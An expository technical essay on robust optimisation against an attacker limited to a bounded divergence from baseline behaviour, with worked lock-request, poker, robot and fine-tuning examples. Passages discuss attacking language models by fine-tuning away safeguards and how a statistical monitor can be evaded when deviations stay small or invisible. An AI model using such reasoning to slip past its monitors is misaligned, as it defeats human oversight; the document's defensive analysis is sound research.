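# Defending against the worst attacker within a bounded divergence of a baseline policy

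## The game, the baseline and the measures of distance

Designers of automated systems often know only roughly how the people and programs that interact with their systems will behave. They have logs or a model of normal behaviour, and some reason to expect that an adversary will depart from it by a limited amount. Robust optimisation against a bounded attacker treats this as a game. The defender first chooses how to act. The attacker, knowing that choice, then picks the behaviour that hurts the defender most from those within a set statistical distance of normal. The defender wants the choice that leaves it best off after the attacker responds.

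The idea is older than its use with language models. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace one root to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand, and another to Peter Huber's 1960s work on data partly contaminated by an arbitrary source. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the general study of optimising for the worst distribution in a set of plausible ones.

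### The max-min problem

Each player follows a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action or text in each situation. Write π for the defender's policy and q for the attacker's. The attacker's policy produces an outcome z, which might be a request, a bet or a movement of an arm, and the value function v(π, z) gives the defender's average result when it follows π and z occurs. The baseline p is the reference policy, the attacker's behaviour before any deviation. A divergence D(q‖p) expresses how far q lies from p; it is zero when the two coincide, and it need not be symmetric. The radius ρ is the largest divergence open to the attacker, and all the policies within that radius make up the divergence ball. The defender solves

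max over π of [ min over q with D(q‖p) ≤ ρ of Σ q(z) v(π, z) ]

where the sum runs over outcomes. For a given π, the quantity in brackets is the robust value of that policy.

The defender moves first in this formula and the attacker replies. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives two reasons not to prepare only for the attack that seems most likely. An attacker could lie about its method to lure the defender into a policy that suits the attacker, and even if one attacker uses the expected method, others may not.

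The formula also assumes that the attacker's interests are exactly opposed to the defender's, which is true of few real attackers. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) reject this zero-sum assumption in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, where they train an attacking and a defending language model together. An attacker rewarded for any failure of the defender could win too easily by making it produce gibberish, so they instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Where the max-min problem sets a hard limit on divergence, they reduce the attacker's reward in proportion to its divergence from a reference model, so the attacker can diverge as far as the reward justifies.

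That may well be the better way to train, but the zero-sum assumption is the safe one for a guarantee. The minimum is taken over every q in the ball, so the defender receives at least the robust value against any attacker in the ball, whatever that attacker's goals are.

The baseline varies widely between papers. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) studies robots that help people with tasks such as scratching an itch. Its baseline is a model of how the person normally moves, and its attacker is a person whose movements lower the robot's reward as far as a limit on divergence permits. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) states the max-min problem for a language model that somebody will later fine-tune (train further on another task). The "attacker" is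 the fine-tuned model, and the centre of the ball is the model that the defender is training, so the ball moves whenever the defender changes its policy. The limit applies to the average divergence over prompts, so the fine-tuned model can change a lot on some prompts if it changes little on the rest.

### One request, three kinds of sender

To illustrate the quantities, suppose an assistant is asked how to open a common lock without its key. Most people who send this question have locked themselves out. Some are careless and will probably damage the door whatever the assistant says. A few are burglars. They all send the same text, so the assistant cannot tell them apart and must answer them all by the same rule. It can answer permissively, with full instructions, or cautiously, with general advice and a locksmith's number.

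| Sender | Share in the baseline | Value of a permissive answer | Value of a cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Careless | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The attacker in this example does not write a cleverer request. It changes the mix of people behind the one that exists.

Under the baseline, the permissive answer is worth 0.90 × 1.0 + 0.09 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.0 = 0.972 on average, and the cautious answer 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.889. A defender who cares only about the average gives the permissive answer, because the cautious answer loses 0.1 on nine senders in ten and gains 0.7 on one in a hundred.

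### Radius zero and unlimited radius

At radius zero the ball contains only the baseline, so the inner minimum has no effect and the problem becomes ordinary average-case optimisation. Sabbaghi and colleagues recover the usual expected-reward objective this way. With an unlimited radius and a divergence such as KL (defined below), the attacker may pick any distribution over the outcomes that the baseline can produce, however rare they are. In the lock example every sender can then be a burglar, so the permissive answer guarantees 0.0 and the cautious one 0.7.

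Both extremes have drawbacks. The figure of 0.972 is correct only if 1% of the traffic is malicious, and the average-case defender has no protection if it is not. The defender who plans only for burglars gives up 0.083 of average value to guard against a population that may never appear.

Poker experiments have measured both drawbacks. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) built strategies tailored to particular poker programs and played them against those programs and others. They counted winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. The strategy tailored to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it but lost to each of the six other programs, by between 305 and 701. A strategy close to a Nash equilibrium (one that limits what any opponent can win, with no model of who the opponent is) lost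 to none of the seven but won only 93 from A60. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) likewise write that equilibrium play in general is overly conservative against weak opponents and cannot exploit their mistakes.

The radius is meant to give the designer something in between, but it is hard to choose. He et al. point out that very unnatural human motions break most robot policies, so a loose limit reveals little about any one policy, while a tight limit can hide failures worth finding. They measure the robot's performance across the whole range of limits instead of picking one.

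### Five ways to measure the attacker's deviation

The radius has no meaning until the designer chooses a divergence. To compare common divergences, we merge the ordinary and careless senders into one benign group, so the baseline is 0.99 benign and 0.01 malicious. If an attacker raises the malicious share to 0.10, the new distribution is q = (0.90, 0.10).

**KL divergence** is the average, under the attacker's distribution, of the log ratio of attacker to baseline probability:

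KL(q‖p) = Σ q(z) ln[q(z)/p(z)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Here the sum is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats.

**Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event:

TV(q, p) = ½ Σ |q(z) − p(z)|

In the example it is 0.09, and it is the same in both directions.

**Chi-squared divergence** adds up the squared differences, each divided by the baseline probability:

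χ²(q‖p) = Σ [q(z) − p(z)]²/p(z)

The benign group contributes 0.008 and the malicious group 0.810, for a total of 0.818 under the formula of Kuhn and colleagues. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) multiplies the formula by ½, which gives 0.409 for the same attacker. Anyone using a chi-squared radius from another work has to check for that factor.

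These measures differ most in how they treat rare outcomes. If the baseline is split evenly between two outcomes and nine percentage points move from one to the other, total variation is again 0.09, but KL falls from 0.144 to 0.016 and chi-squared from 0.818 to 0.032. An attacker with a fixed KL or chi-squared radius therefore has much less room to make a rare outcome more likely than to shift the balance between two common ones, while total variation allows the same room for both.

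**A density-ratio cap** limits how many times more likely than the baseline the attacker may make any outcome:

q(z) ≤ c · p(z) for every z

Our attacker multiplies the malicious share by ten, which is possible only if the cap c is at least 10. Duchi and Namkoong interpret a cap of 1/α as allowing exactly the distributions of subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the baseline. A cap of 10 therefore protects the defender against the worst tenth of its normal traffic, and q = (0.90, 0.10) is the distribution of that tenth when it contains every burglar.

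**A contamination ball** contains all mixtures that follow the baseline with probability 1 − ε and are arbitrary otherwise:

q = (1 − ε)p + εr, for any distribution r

If r is entirely malicious, the attacker needs ε = 1/11, or about 0.091, to reach a malicious share of 0.10. The definition is equivalent to a lower bound on the attacker's probabilities, q(z) ≥ (1 − ε)p(z), whereas the density-ratio cap is an upper bound.

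Every distribution in a contamination ball lies within total variation ε of the baseline, but some distributions within that distance are outside the ball. For example, removing all the burglars changes total variation by only 0.01, but no contamination ball with ε below 1 includes the resulting distribution, because every distribution in such a ball keeps some of the baseline traffic, burglars included.

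Johanson and colleagues used the contamination ball in poker. They imagine a designer who has a model of last year's program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands in the old way. The designer wants protection against any play in the other 25%. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the same construction as a game that opens with a coin toss only the opponent sees. Depending on the result, the opponent either must follow the fixed strategy or can play freely.

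Johanson and colleagues varied the coin's bias across its full range against two modelled opponents. Near the tailored end, giving up a small amount of winnings against the model greatly reduced how much a perfect adversary could win. They measured this in a simplified version of the game and warn that the amounts may differ in full poker.

### Why the direction of KL matters

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. For the attacker with 10% malicious traffic, KL(q‖p) = 0.144 but KL(p‖q) = 0.071. The order matters far more than this factor of two suggests when one distribution assigns zero probability to something the other does not, as two further attackers show. One sends only malicious traffic. The other faces a baseline in which burglars never appear, and introduces them at a rate of 1%.

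| Measure | Baseline (0.99, 0.01), attacker (0.90, 0.10) | Baseline (0.99, 0.01), attacker (0, 1) | Baseline (1, 0), attacker (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p), nats | 0.144 | 4.61 | infinite |
| KL(p‖q), nats | 0.071 | infinite | 0.010 |
| Total variation | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Chi-squared, without the ½ | 0.818 | 99 | infinite |
| Smallest sufficient cap c | 10 | 100 | none |
| Smallest sufficient ε | 0.091 | 1 | 0.01 |

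KL(q‖p) contains the term q(z) ln[q(z)/p(z)]. If the attacker does something that the baseline never does, even once in a million times, the denominator is zero and the divergence is infinite, so no finite radius admits that attacker. Dropping a normal behaviour keeps the divergence finite. The attacker that abandons all benign traffic reaches ln 100, or 4.61 nats, which is the largest finite divergence from that baseline, so increasing the radius beyond 4.61 adds no attackers to the ball.

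KL(p‖q), by contrast, stays finite when the attacker adds a new behaviour and becomes infinite when the attacker gives up an old one. For this reason, Kuhn and colleagues treat the two directions of KL as separate kinds of ball.

Most of the work on bounded attackers uses KL(q‖p), which is the natural choice for an attacker who specialises in the worst of what already happens. It is a poor choice when the baseline gives zero probability to requests that could occur. If a designer estimates p by counting past requests, every request that nobody has yet sent gets probability zero, so the KL ball excludes every new attack. Chi-squared divergence and the density-ratio cap have the same problem. Total variation and the contamination ball can include new attacks, and in the last column of the table a total variation radius or an ε of 0.01 is enough to include the burglars. Kuhn and colleagues note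 that much of the DRO literature excludes new attacks again by restricting the total variation ball to outcomes that the baseline can produce.

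## What the ball contains and why an attacker would stay inside it

The max-min problem doesn't specify what the attacker changes. It could be the requests that reach an assistant, the way a person moves beside a robot, or the defender's own model after somebody else has trained it further. The mathematics is much the same in each case, but the cases differ in what the ball protects against and why we would expect an attacker to stay inside it.

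### Fixed and moving centres

In the lock example, the baseline is a distribution over the people who send a request. The assistant's answer doesn't affect that distribution, so the centre of the ball stays fixed, and the defender can only change how much it loses to each kind of sender.

The centre is also fixed when the attacker is a human partner, as in the robot study by He and colleagues. The baseline there is a person's way of responding to the robot arm, so the same human policy produces different movements with different robots.

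Some versions of the problem have no real attacker. In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2014) consider a statistician whose model is only roughly right. An imaginary opponent picks the worst set of beliefs within a KL ball around the statistician's own. They perturb only the quantities that affect the loss, which keeps the problem manageable when the full model has many parameters.

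A ball around a distribution of prompts could similarly contain distributions over whole texts, or over a few categories such as ordinary, careless and malicious. Merging outcomes into categories never increases the KL divergence, so an attacker within the radius on whole texts is also within it on categories, but the reverse does not hold. An attacker could leave the mix of categories unchanged and replace every malicious text with a far more effective one. The divergence between categories would then be zero, but the values in the defender's table would be wrong.

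In the fine-tuning problem of Sabbaghi and colleagues, the ball's centre moves with the defender's model, so the defender can change both which outcomes an attacker can reach and how much divergence each one requires. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1% of the time. A KL radius of 0.3 on that prompt lets fine-tuning raise the rate to about 15.8%. If the defender first trains the rate down to 0.01%, the same radius allows only about 5.6%. A rate of exactly zero would make the answer unreachable, but language models ordinarily give every text some nonzero probability.

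A defender who can move the ball might move it somewhere useless, for example to a model that refuses everything. To discourage this, Sabbaghi and colleagues also penalise the defender's model for diverging from the model as it was before this stage of training. Their problem therefore has a hard limit on the attacker's divergence from the defender's model and a soft penalty on the defender's divergence from a fixed reference.

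Neither kind of ball can replace the other. The fine-tuning ball holds the distribution of prompts constant, so it offers no protection against someone who sends unusual requests to an unaltered model. A ball around the prompts assumes that nobody has altered the model.

### Reasons for a limit, and how they fail

Nothing in the formula keeps a real attacker inside the ball. The designer has to give a reason why an attacker would stay there, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that reason.

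People could in theory move in any way, but in practice they do not, so He and colleagues argue that purely adversarial movement is less likely and therefore less of a concern. An attacker may also have its own reasons to look normal, such as a filter that blocks incoherent text. This argument fails if the attacker loses nothing by behaving strangely, and later evidence on language models shows that some attackers do leave the ball. A user with no hostile intent may also fall outside it, since a person with a tremor may move quite unlike the designer's model of a normal person.

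In fine-tuning, ordinary training practice limits divergence from the starting model. Some methods penalise it explicitly, and others restrict it indirectly through small learning rates, early stopping, or adapters that train only a small set of added parameters. To check this, Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned several models on school mathematics, and most runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token. This is decent evidence about a customer who wants a better mathematics tutor, but much weaker evidence about someone trying to remove a model's safeguards, because that person chooses the learning rate and decides when to stop.

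A third reason is to avoid detection, since a large deviation leaves statistical traces. Suppose a monitor sees n independent observations, all from the baseline p or all from a known alternative q, and sums ln[p(z)/q(z)] over them. *Quantum Relative Entropy* (Blue, 2024) gives the expected sum as n·KL(p‖q) if the baseline produced the data and −n·KL(q‖p) if the alternative did. On average, each observation therefore adds evidence equal to the corresponding divergence, in nats.

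The monitor can raise a false alarm about normal behaviour or miss the attacker. The Chernoff–Stein lemma gives the lowest achievable rate of one error when the other must stay below a fixed level. If the monitor caps its false alarms, the lowest miss rate shrinks roughly as exp(−n·KL(p‖q)). If it caps its misses, the lowest false-alarm rate shrinks roughly as exp(−n·KL(q‖p)). TU Berlin's *Applications to Error Probability Analysis* lists confusing these two exponents as a common mistake. The difference matters here because the usual ball limits KL(q‖p), so a monitor that catches most attackers of radius ρ must have a false-alarm rate of at least about exp(−nρ).

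For the attacker that raises the malicious share from 1% to 10%, KL(q‖p) is 0.144 and KL(p‖q) is 0.071. To leading order, a monitor that caps its miss rate needs about 48 observations to reduce its false alarm rate to one in a thousand, while one that caps its false alarm rate needs about 97 to reduce its miss rate to the same level.

These figures assume that the monitor can see who is malicious. In the lock example it cannot, because every sender types the same words. The divergence between the texts is therefore zero, and the monitor could not detect the change however many texts it read. More generally, the lemma concerns what the monitor observes, but the defender's losses may depend on things the monitor never observes. Detection also does not restrain an attacker if the operator ignores alarms, the attacker does not mind getting caught, or a single act does all the damage.

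The last reason is that the baseline is only an estimate, and the defender wants to do well even if that estimate is somewhat wrong. Papamichalis, Ruane and colleagues (2026), in *Decision—Theoretic Robustness for Network Models*, use a KL ball for this purpose in models of brain connections and village friendships. They also show that the effect of a small error depends heavily on the decision. Near the threshold at which a network breaks apart, the leading term in the worst-case risk grows as the inverse fourth power of the distance to the threshold, so a radius that is harmless elsewhere can overturn a conclusion there.

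This reason fails when the estimation error is large or of a kind the ball excludes, such as a type of request missing from the logs. It also does not apply to deliberate attacks, because collecting more logs reduces estimation error but not an attacker's freedom to deviate.

### Calibrating the radius

Watson and Holmes consider the calibration of a KL ball an open problem, even though many applications use the divergence. They cite a proposal by McCulloch that translates the radius into the bias of a coin. For instance, a coin that lands heads 87% of the time lies 0.3 nats from a fair one. They doubt that this carries over to every continuous distribution. The methods below each give a definite number, but they measure somewhat different things.

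If the only concern is sampling error, the radius can be set statistically. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes two rules in use, both for n observations that fall into K categories. The first uses the fact that, as n grows, 2n times the divergence of the observed frequencies from the true distribution approaches a chi-squared distribution (not to be confused with the chi-squared divergence) with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The second uses a bound that holds for every n, under which the divergence exceeds r with probability at most (n + 1)^K · exp(−nr).

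With 1,000 requests and three kinds of sender, the first rule gives a 95% radius of 0.003 nats and the second gives 0.024. Both measure KL(p‖q), where p is the observed frequencies, but KL(q‖p) is nearly the same at such short distances. The smaller radius lets the malicious share rise from 1% to about 2%, which covers sampling error and very little else. Neither rule works for a distribution over whole texts, because almost every prompt is new and there are far more categories than observations.

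Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, tie the radius to detection instead. Their decision maker is an investor or consumer who distrusts his own model of the economy. They start with a penalty on divergence, which does the work of the temperature λ, and compute the worst-case model that goes with it. They then imagine a statistician who thinks the baseline and the worst case equally likely beforehand, sees N observations, and picks whichever model fits better. The detection-error probability is the chance of picking the wrong one:

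error = ½ E[min(L, 1)]

Here L is the probability of the data under the worst case divided by its probability under the baseline, and the average is over data drawn from the baseline. An error of 0.5 means the two models cannot be told apart from the data. The designer sets the penalty so that the worst case remains hard to detect with the data available.

The exact error is often hard to compute, so Anderson and colleagues also use an upper bound, ½ E[L^α] for any α between 0 and 1. In their simplest example, the worst case shifts the mean of a normally distributed shock by g standard deviations per quarter. The KL divergence over N quarters is then Ng²/2, and the tightest bound on the error is ½ exp(−Ng²/8). For 200 quarters, or fifty years of data, these formulas give the following values.

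| Shift g per quarter | KL over the whole record, nats | Upper bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.495 | 0.444 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.389 | 0.240 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.184 | 0.079 |
| 0.40 | 16 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

Anderson and colleagues judge that shifts somewhat below 0.2 are hard to detect and a shift of 0.4 is easy to detect. On that view, the radius should be a little under 4 nats for the whole record, or 0.02 nats per quarter. They calculate that fear of deviations this size could still explain a substantial part of the extra return investors receive for holding risky assets.

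They also found that the same penalty produced a worst case that was easier to detect in economies where consumption growth had a persistent component. They therefore recommend resetting the penalty for each environment based on its detection errors. A temperature copied from one problem to another can correspond to a very different radius.

The paper describes its detection problem as too simple by design. The problem has two models, equal prior odds, equal losses for both kinds of error, and a fixed amount of data. Someone monitoring for attackers usually expects them to be rare, loses more from a miss than from a false alarm, and can keep collecting data. Each of these differences would change which deviations count as hard to detect.

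In that method the radius also depends on the decision, because each decision has its own worst case. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) removes this dependence. It sets the neighbourhood so that the probability of error in telling any model inside it from the baseline is at least a chosen level.

Watson and Holmes offer a more practical check for designers who represent the baseline by a set of samples. They suggest considering radii only up to the point where the worst case puts 99% of the weight on 1% of the samples. That point is at least 4.5 nats from the baseline, so the check rules out only large radii. It identifies where the calculation depends on very few samples, but doesn't indicate whether any attacker would go that far.

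A designer can also avoid choosing a radius in advance. *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics* (2025) computes the smallest KL deviation that would push an estimate past a threshold, such as 95% of its original value. The lock example has a similar break-even point at about 0.18 nats, where the mix is 78.1% ordinary, 10.7% careless and 11.2% malicious, and the permissive and cautious answers are both worth 0.867. At any smaller radius, the permissive answer is better against every attacker in the ball. The designer then has to judge whether an elevenfold rise in burglars is plausible, which is easier than judging 0.18 nats in the abstract.

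### RIGID and the curve over all radii

He and colleagues go further and compute the worst case at many radii. Their method, RIGID, replaces the limit on divergence with a price. With R for the robot's reward, it trains a simulated person to maximise

−R − λ · divergence

A very large λ gives a person who behaves like the baseline, and λ = 0 gives a pure saboteur.

The baseline person and the adversary are both neural networks that produce long sequences of movement, so nobody can calculate the divergence directly. RIGID estimates it with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell two sources of data apart. The discriminator is trained to output −1 for baseline movements and +1 for the adversary's. Training alternates between the adversary and the discriminator, and the adversary is penalized for movements that the discriminator can distinguish from the baseline's.

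He and colleagues describe the resulting quantity as the chi-squared divergence of the adversary from the baseline. The proof in their appendix arrives at a different one:

Σ [q(z) − p(z)]² / [q(z) + p(z)]

This sum never exceeds 2 because the attacker's probability appears in the denominator. For the burglars who appear at a rate of 1% where there were none before, the sum is only 0.01, while the chi-squared divergence is infinite. The limit in RIGID is therefore more permissive towards new behaviour than a true chi-squared limit, which is probably an advantage when searching for failures.

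The experiments use one simulated task. A person sitting beside a robot arm has an itch on the forearm or upper arm, and only the person knows where. The robot earns reward for scratching the itch and loses reward for touching the person elsewhere. To create the baseline person, the researchers trained a human policy and a robot policy together. They then froze the human policy and trained a new robot to assist it. The new robot succeeded almost every time with that policy. Forty recorded interactions, about ten minutes in all, served as the discriminator's examples of normal behaviour.

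RIGID then trains with values of λ from 0.00001 to 10, adding more values where naturalness changes most abruptly. One curve takes 54 training runs and 648 processor-core hours. Each run gives a point whose horizontal position is naturalness, the share of movements that the discriminator classifies as the baseline, and whose height is the harm to the robot's reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The outermost points form the curve, and a smaller area beneath it generally means a more robust robot. The standard robot often failed against people with naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8.

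The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.630 for the standard robot. A robot trained with several different human policies scored 0.584, but its success rate with normal partners fell from 100% to 83%. Another existing method, PALM, which learns a compact representation of varied human behaviour, scored 0.668 with 95% success. He et al. write that existing methods improve on the standard robot, but by their own figures PALM is worse on both measures. Retraining the standard robot on failures that RIGID had found gave the best result, lowering the area to 0.473 while the success rate stayed at 100%. This robot had an advantage, because the test searches for the same kind of failure it was trained on.

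He and colleagues then compared the curve with the movements of real people in virtual reality. Eight novices worked with the robot normally, and one of the authors tried to make it fail. For both robots, all of these movements fell under the curve, meaning that RIGID had found more harmful movements at a similar level of naturalness. The author who played the attacker also found the robot with the larger area easier to break. Fifteen other novices judged whether movements with similar scores looked equally natural, and their answers broadly agreed with the discriminator. In two studies with five raters each, movements that scored as more harmful looked more dangerous, and those that scored as more natural looked closer to the original.

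The curve picked out the weaker robot, which is encouraging for a measure of relative robustness. But nine people are too few to establish that the curve contains every failure, and another experiment suggests that it doesn't. A search that replaced the discriminator with a distance computed directly from samples found some failures that the first version had missed. Naturalness here also means resemblance to one simulated person, and the discriminator has no memory, so it can overlook behaviour that is odd only in its timing.

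### What a radius of 0.3 permits

The same radius means different things under different divergences, and the difference is clearest for rare events. Suppose an event has a baseline probability p of one in a million, and let a be the largest probability the attacker can give it.

Under KL, divide all outcomes into those that belong to the event and those that do not. Merging outcomes cannot increase the divergence, so every attacker in the ball satisfies

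a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)] ≤ ρ

The bound is exact because the attacker can reach equality by multiplying the probability of every outcome in the event by a/p and that of every other outcome by (1 − a)/(1 − p). With ρ = 0.3, the solution is a ≈ 0.032, and the two terms are 0.332 and −0.031.

Under chi-squared divergence, the two terms add up to (a − p)²/[p(1 − p)]. Setting this equal to ρ gives a = p + √[ρp(1 − p)], or about 0.00055. Some authors include an extra factor of ½ in the divergence, which makes a about 0.00078. Under total variation, the attacker can move 30 percentage points of probability onto the event, so a = p + 0.3. A density-ratio cap of e^0.3, or about 1.35, gives a = 1.35p.

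| Limit on the attacker | Largest probability if the baseline is one in a million | Largest probability if the baseline is one half | KL radius that permits the same for the rare event |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 0.3 nats | 3.2% | 87% | 0.3 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 0.3 | 0.055% | 77% | 0.0029 |
| Total variation of 0.3 | 30% | 80% | 3.5 |
| Density-ratio cap of e^0.3 | 0.000135% | 67% | 0.000000055 |

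The four limits are fairly close for the common event but differ by a factor of more than 200,000 for the rare one. KL is looser than total variation when the baseline probability is one half and much stricter when it is one in a million. No single conversion factor can therefore turn a radius on one scale into a radius on another. The scales also have different maximum values. Total variation cannot exceed 1, while for this rare event KL can reach 13.8 nats and chi-squared divergence can reach about a million.

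Under KL divergence, making the event rarer under the baseline does little to limit the attacker. If the baseline probability falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the attacker can still raise it to 1.3%. Under chi-squared divergence, the same drop lowers the attacker's limit a thousandfold, to about one in two million.

A KL radius of 0.3 can also mean different things. In the table, the radius limits the divergence of the whole distribution over outcomes. The 0.3 nats reported by Sabbaghi and colleagues is an average per token, and an answer may contain hundreds of tokens.

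## The attacker's best response inside the ball

Once the defender's policy is fixed, finding the worst attacker in the ball is a constrained minimisation problem. For a KL ball, calculus gives the solution except for one number, which a simple numerical search can find.

### From the constraint to the tilted distribution

Write v(z) for the value of outcome z under the defender's fixed policy. The attacker chooses q to make the average Σ q(z) v(z) as small as possible, subject to KL(q‖p) ≤ ρ and to its probabilities adding up to 1. Lagrange's method attaches a price to each constraint:

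L = Σ q(z) v(z) + λ[KL(q‖p) − ρ] + μ[Σ q(z) − 1]

The price of divergence, λ, is the temperature. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each q(z) is zero:

v(z) + λ ln[q(z)/p(z)] + λ + μ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every outcome, so ln[q(z)/p(z)] equals −v(z)/λ plus a constant. The constant has to make the probabilities add up to 1, which gives the worst attacker:

q\*(z) = p(z) exp(−v(z)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ p(z) exp(−v(z)/λ)

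This reweighting is called exponential tilting. If one outcome is worse than another by λ, the attacker multiplies the baseline odds of the worse one against the better one by e, or about 2.7. Outcomes of equal value keep their relative proportions. The attacker concentrates on the worst outcomes when λ is small and stays close to the baseline when λ is large.

The robust value follows from an identity that holds for any q:

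Σ q(z) v(z) + λ KL(q‖p) = −λ ln Z + λ KL(q‖q\*)

The last term is never negative, so the left side is always at least −λ ln Z. An attacker inside the ball has a divergence of at most ρ, so the defender's average value against it is at least −λ ln Z − λρ. This is true for every positive λ, and the defender can use whichever λ gives the highest guarantee:

robust value = max over λ > 0 of { −λ ln E_p[exp(−v/λ)] − λρ }

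E_p is the average under the baseline. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the formula gives the exact minimum at the best λ whenever the radius is positive. A designer can therefore search over one number instead of all the distributions in the ball. A suboptimal λ still gives a valid guarantee, though possibly a poor one. For the permissive answer in the lock example, at a radius of 0.471 nats, the guarantee is 0.413 with λ = 0.1, 0.767 with the best choice, λ = 0.3, and 0.492 with λ = 1.

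### The lock example solved

For the permissive answer, the values are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0. With λ = 0.3, the three tilted weights are:

- ordinary: 0.90 × exp(−1.0/0.3) = 0.0321
- careless: 0.09 × exp(−0.8/0.3) = 0.0063
- malicious: 0.01 × exp(0) = 0.0100

They add up to 0.0484, and dividing each by that total gives the attacker's mix of senders. This mix's divergence from the baseline is 0.471 nats. At the same radius, the worst attacker against the cautious answer has a much lower temperature, about 0.063 (close to 1/16).

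| Mix of senders | Ordinary | Careless | Malicious | Permissive answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.972 | 0.889 |
| Worst for the permissive answer | 66.4% | 12.9% | 20.7% | 0.767 | – |
| Worst for the cautious answer | 56.8% | 27.9% | 15.3% | – | 0.842 |

The permissive answer was better by 0.083 under the baseline and is now worse by 0.075. Nearly all of its loss comes from burglars, whose share rises twentyfold. Against the cautious answer, the attacker sends many more burglars and careless homeowners, because a burglar causes only slightly more loss than a careless homeowner and careless homeowners are nine times as common.

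The temperature is also the rate at which the robust value falls as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.471 nats, adding 0.01 nats would lower the robust value of the permissive answer by about 0.003 and that of the cautious answer by about 0.0006.

The preferred answer switches at a radius of about 0.189 nats, where both robust values are 0.862. The break-even point given earlier, about 0.18 nats, is slightly lower because it is the smallest radius at which the ball contains an attacker against whom the cautious answer does as well as the permissive one. Each answer's robust value, however, is calculated against its own worst attacker. At a radius of 0.185, for instance, the permissive answer has the better guarantee even though the cautious answer would do better against some attackers in the ball.

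The ball in the lock example stops growing at 4.61 nats, and other baselines have a similar limit. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (Kocuk, 2020) proves that with finitely many outcomes the largest possible KL divergence is ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest baseline probability. Kocuk tests radii from 0% to 25% of this maximum. In the lock example, 0.471 nats is about 10% of the maximum.

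### Why this amounts to risk aversion

The attacker's policy q does not appear in the formula for the robust value. What remains, apart from the charge λρ, is

−λ ln E_p[exp(−v/λ)]

which is an average over the baseline alone. Up to a change of sign, it is what finance calls the entropic risk measure. It is the amount that a person with a particular dislike of risk would accept in place of an uncertain value v. With λ = 0.3, an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 0.20 to this person, compared with an average of 0.5. As λ grows the figure approaches the average, and as λ shrinks it approaches the worst possible value.

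A defender who fears an attacker penalized λ per unit of divergence therefore ranks its policies the same way as a risk-averse defender who believes the attacker follows the baseline. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) uses this equivalence to replace a game against a hypothetical opponent with one modified objective. Its parameter β corresponds to −1/λ. Positive values of β describe an optimist who expects the world to deviate from the baseline in helpful ways.

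The defender doesn't have to model the attacker. It only needs to know how its own results vary under normal behaviour, so the method treats dangerous and harmless variation alike. If an answer's value depends on whether the reader owns a screwdriver, the worst attacker in the ball sends more readers without screwdrivers, and the policy's robust value falls even if no real attacker would do this.

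Kocuk applied the KL ball to two standard planning problems, how much stock to order and where to build facilities, and tested the plans on new data. The robust plans cost slightly more on average than plans optimized for the historical data alone, but their costs varied much less and their worst outcomes were considerably better.

The equivalence is exact for a fixed penalty coefficient λ, but the ball fixes the radius instead, and the two can favour different policies. With λ = 0.3 for both answers, the entropic value is 0.909 for the permissive answer and 0.887 for the cautious one, so the defender gives the permissive answer. With a radius of 0.471 for both, the defender gives the cautious answer. At λ = 0.3, the attacker moves 0.471 nats when facing the permissive answer but only 0.008 nats when facing the cautious one, because it has little to gain there. A fixed λ therefore compares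 the answers against attackers of very different strength, so it can be misleading to read a result obtained with a divergence penalty as a guarantee over a ball.

The robust value concerns an average, but a bound on the probability of a bad outcome follows from it. Noorani and colleagues derive one for rewards with a known maximum. In the notation used here, if no value exceeds v_max, then for every attacker in the ball

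probability that v ≤ x is at most (v_max − robust value) / (v_max − x)

For the permissive answer at 0.471 nats, with v_max = 1 and x = 0, the bound is 0.233. The largest share of burglars the ball allows is about 0.213, which the attacker reaches by keeping the other two kinds of sender in their baseline proportions, so the bound is only slightly loose in this case.

### The mean-variance approximation

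When λ is large compared with the spread of values, the entropic formula has a simple expansion:

−λ ln E_p[exp(−v/λ)] ≈ mean − variance/(2λ)

Subtracting λρ and choosing the best λ, which is √(variance/(2ρ)), gives

robust value ≈ mean − √(2ρ · variance)

A designer can compute this from two familiar statistics. A small ball can allow more loss than one might expect because the loss grows with the square root of the radius, so dividing the radius by 100 only divides the loss by 10.

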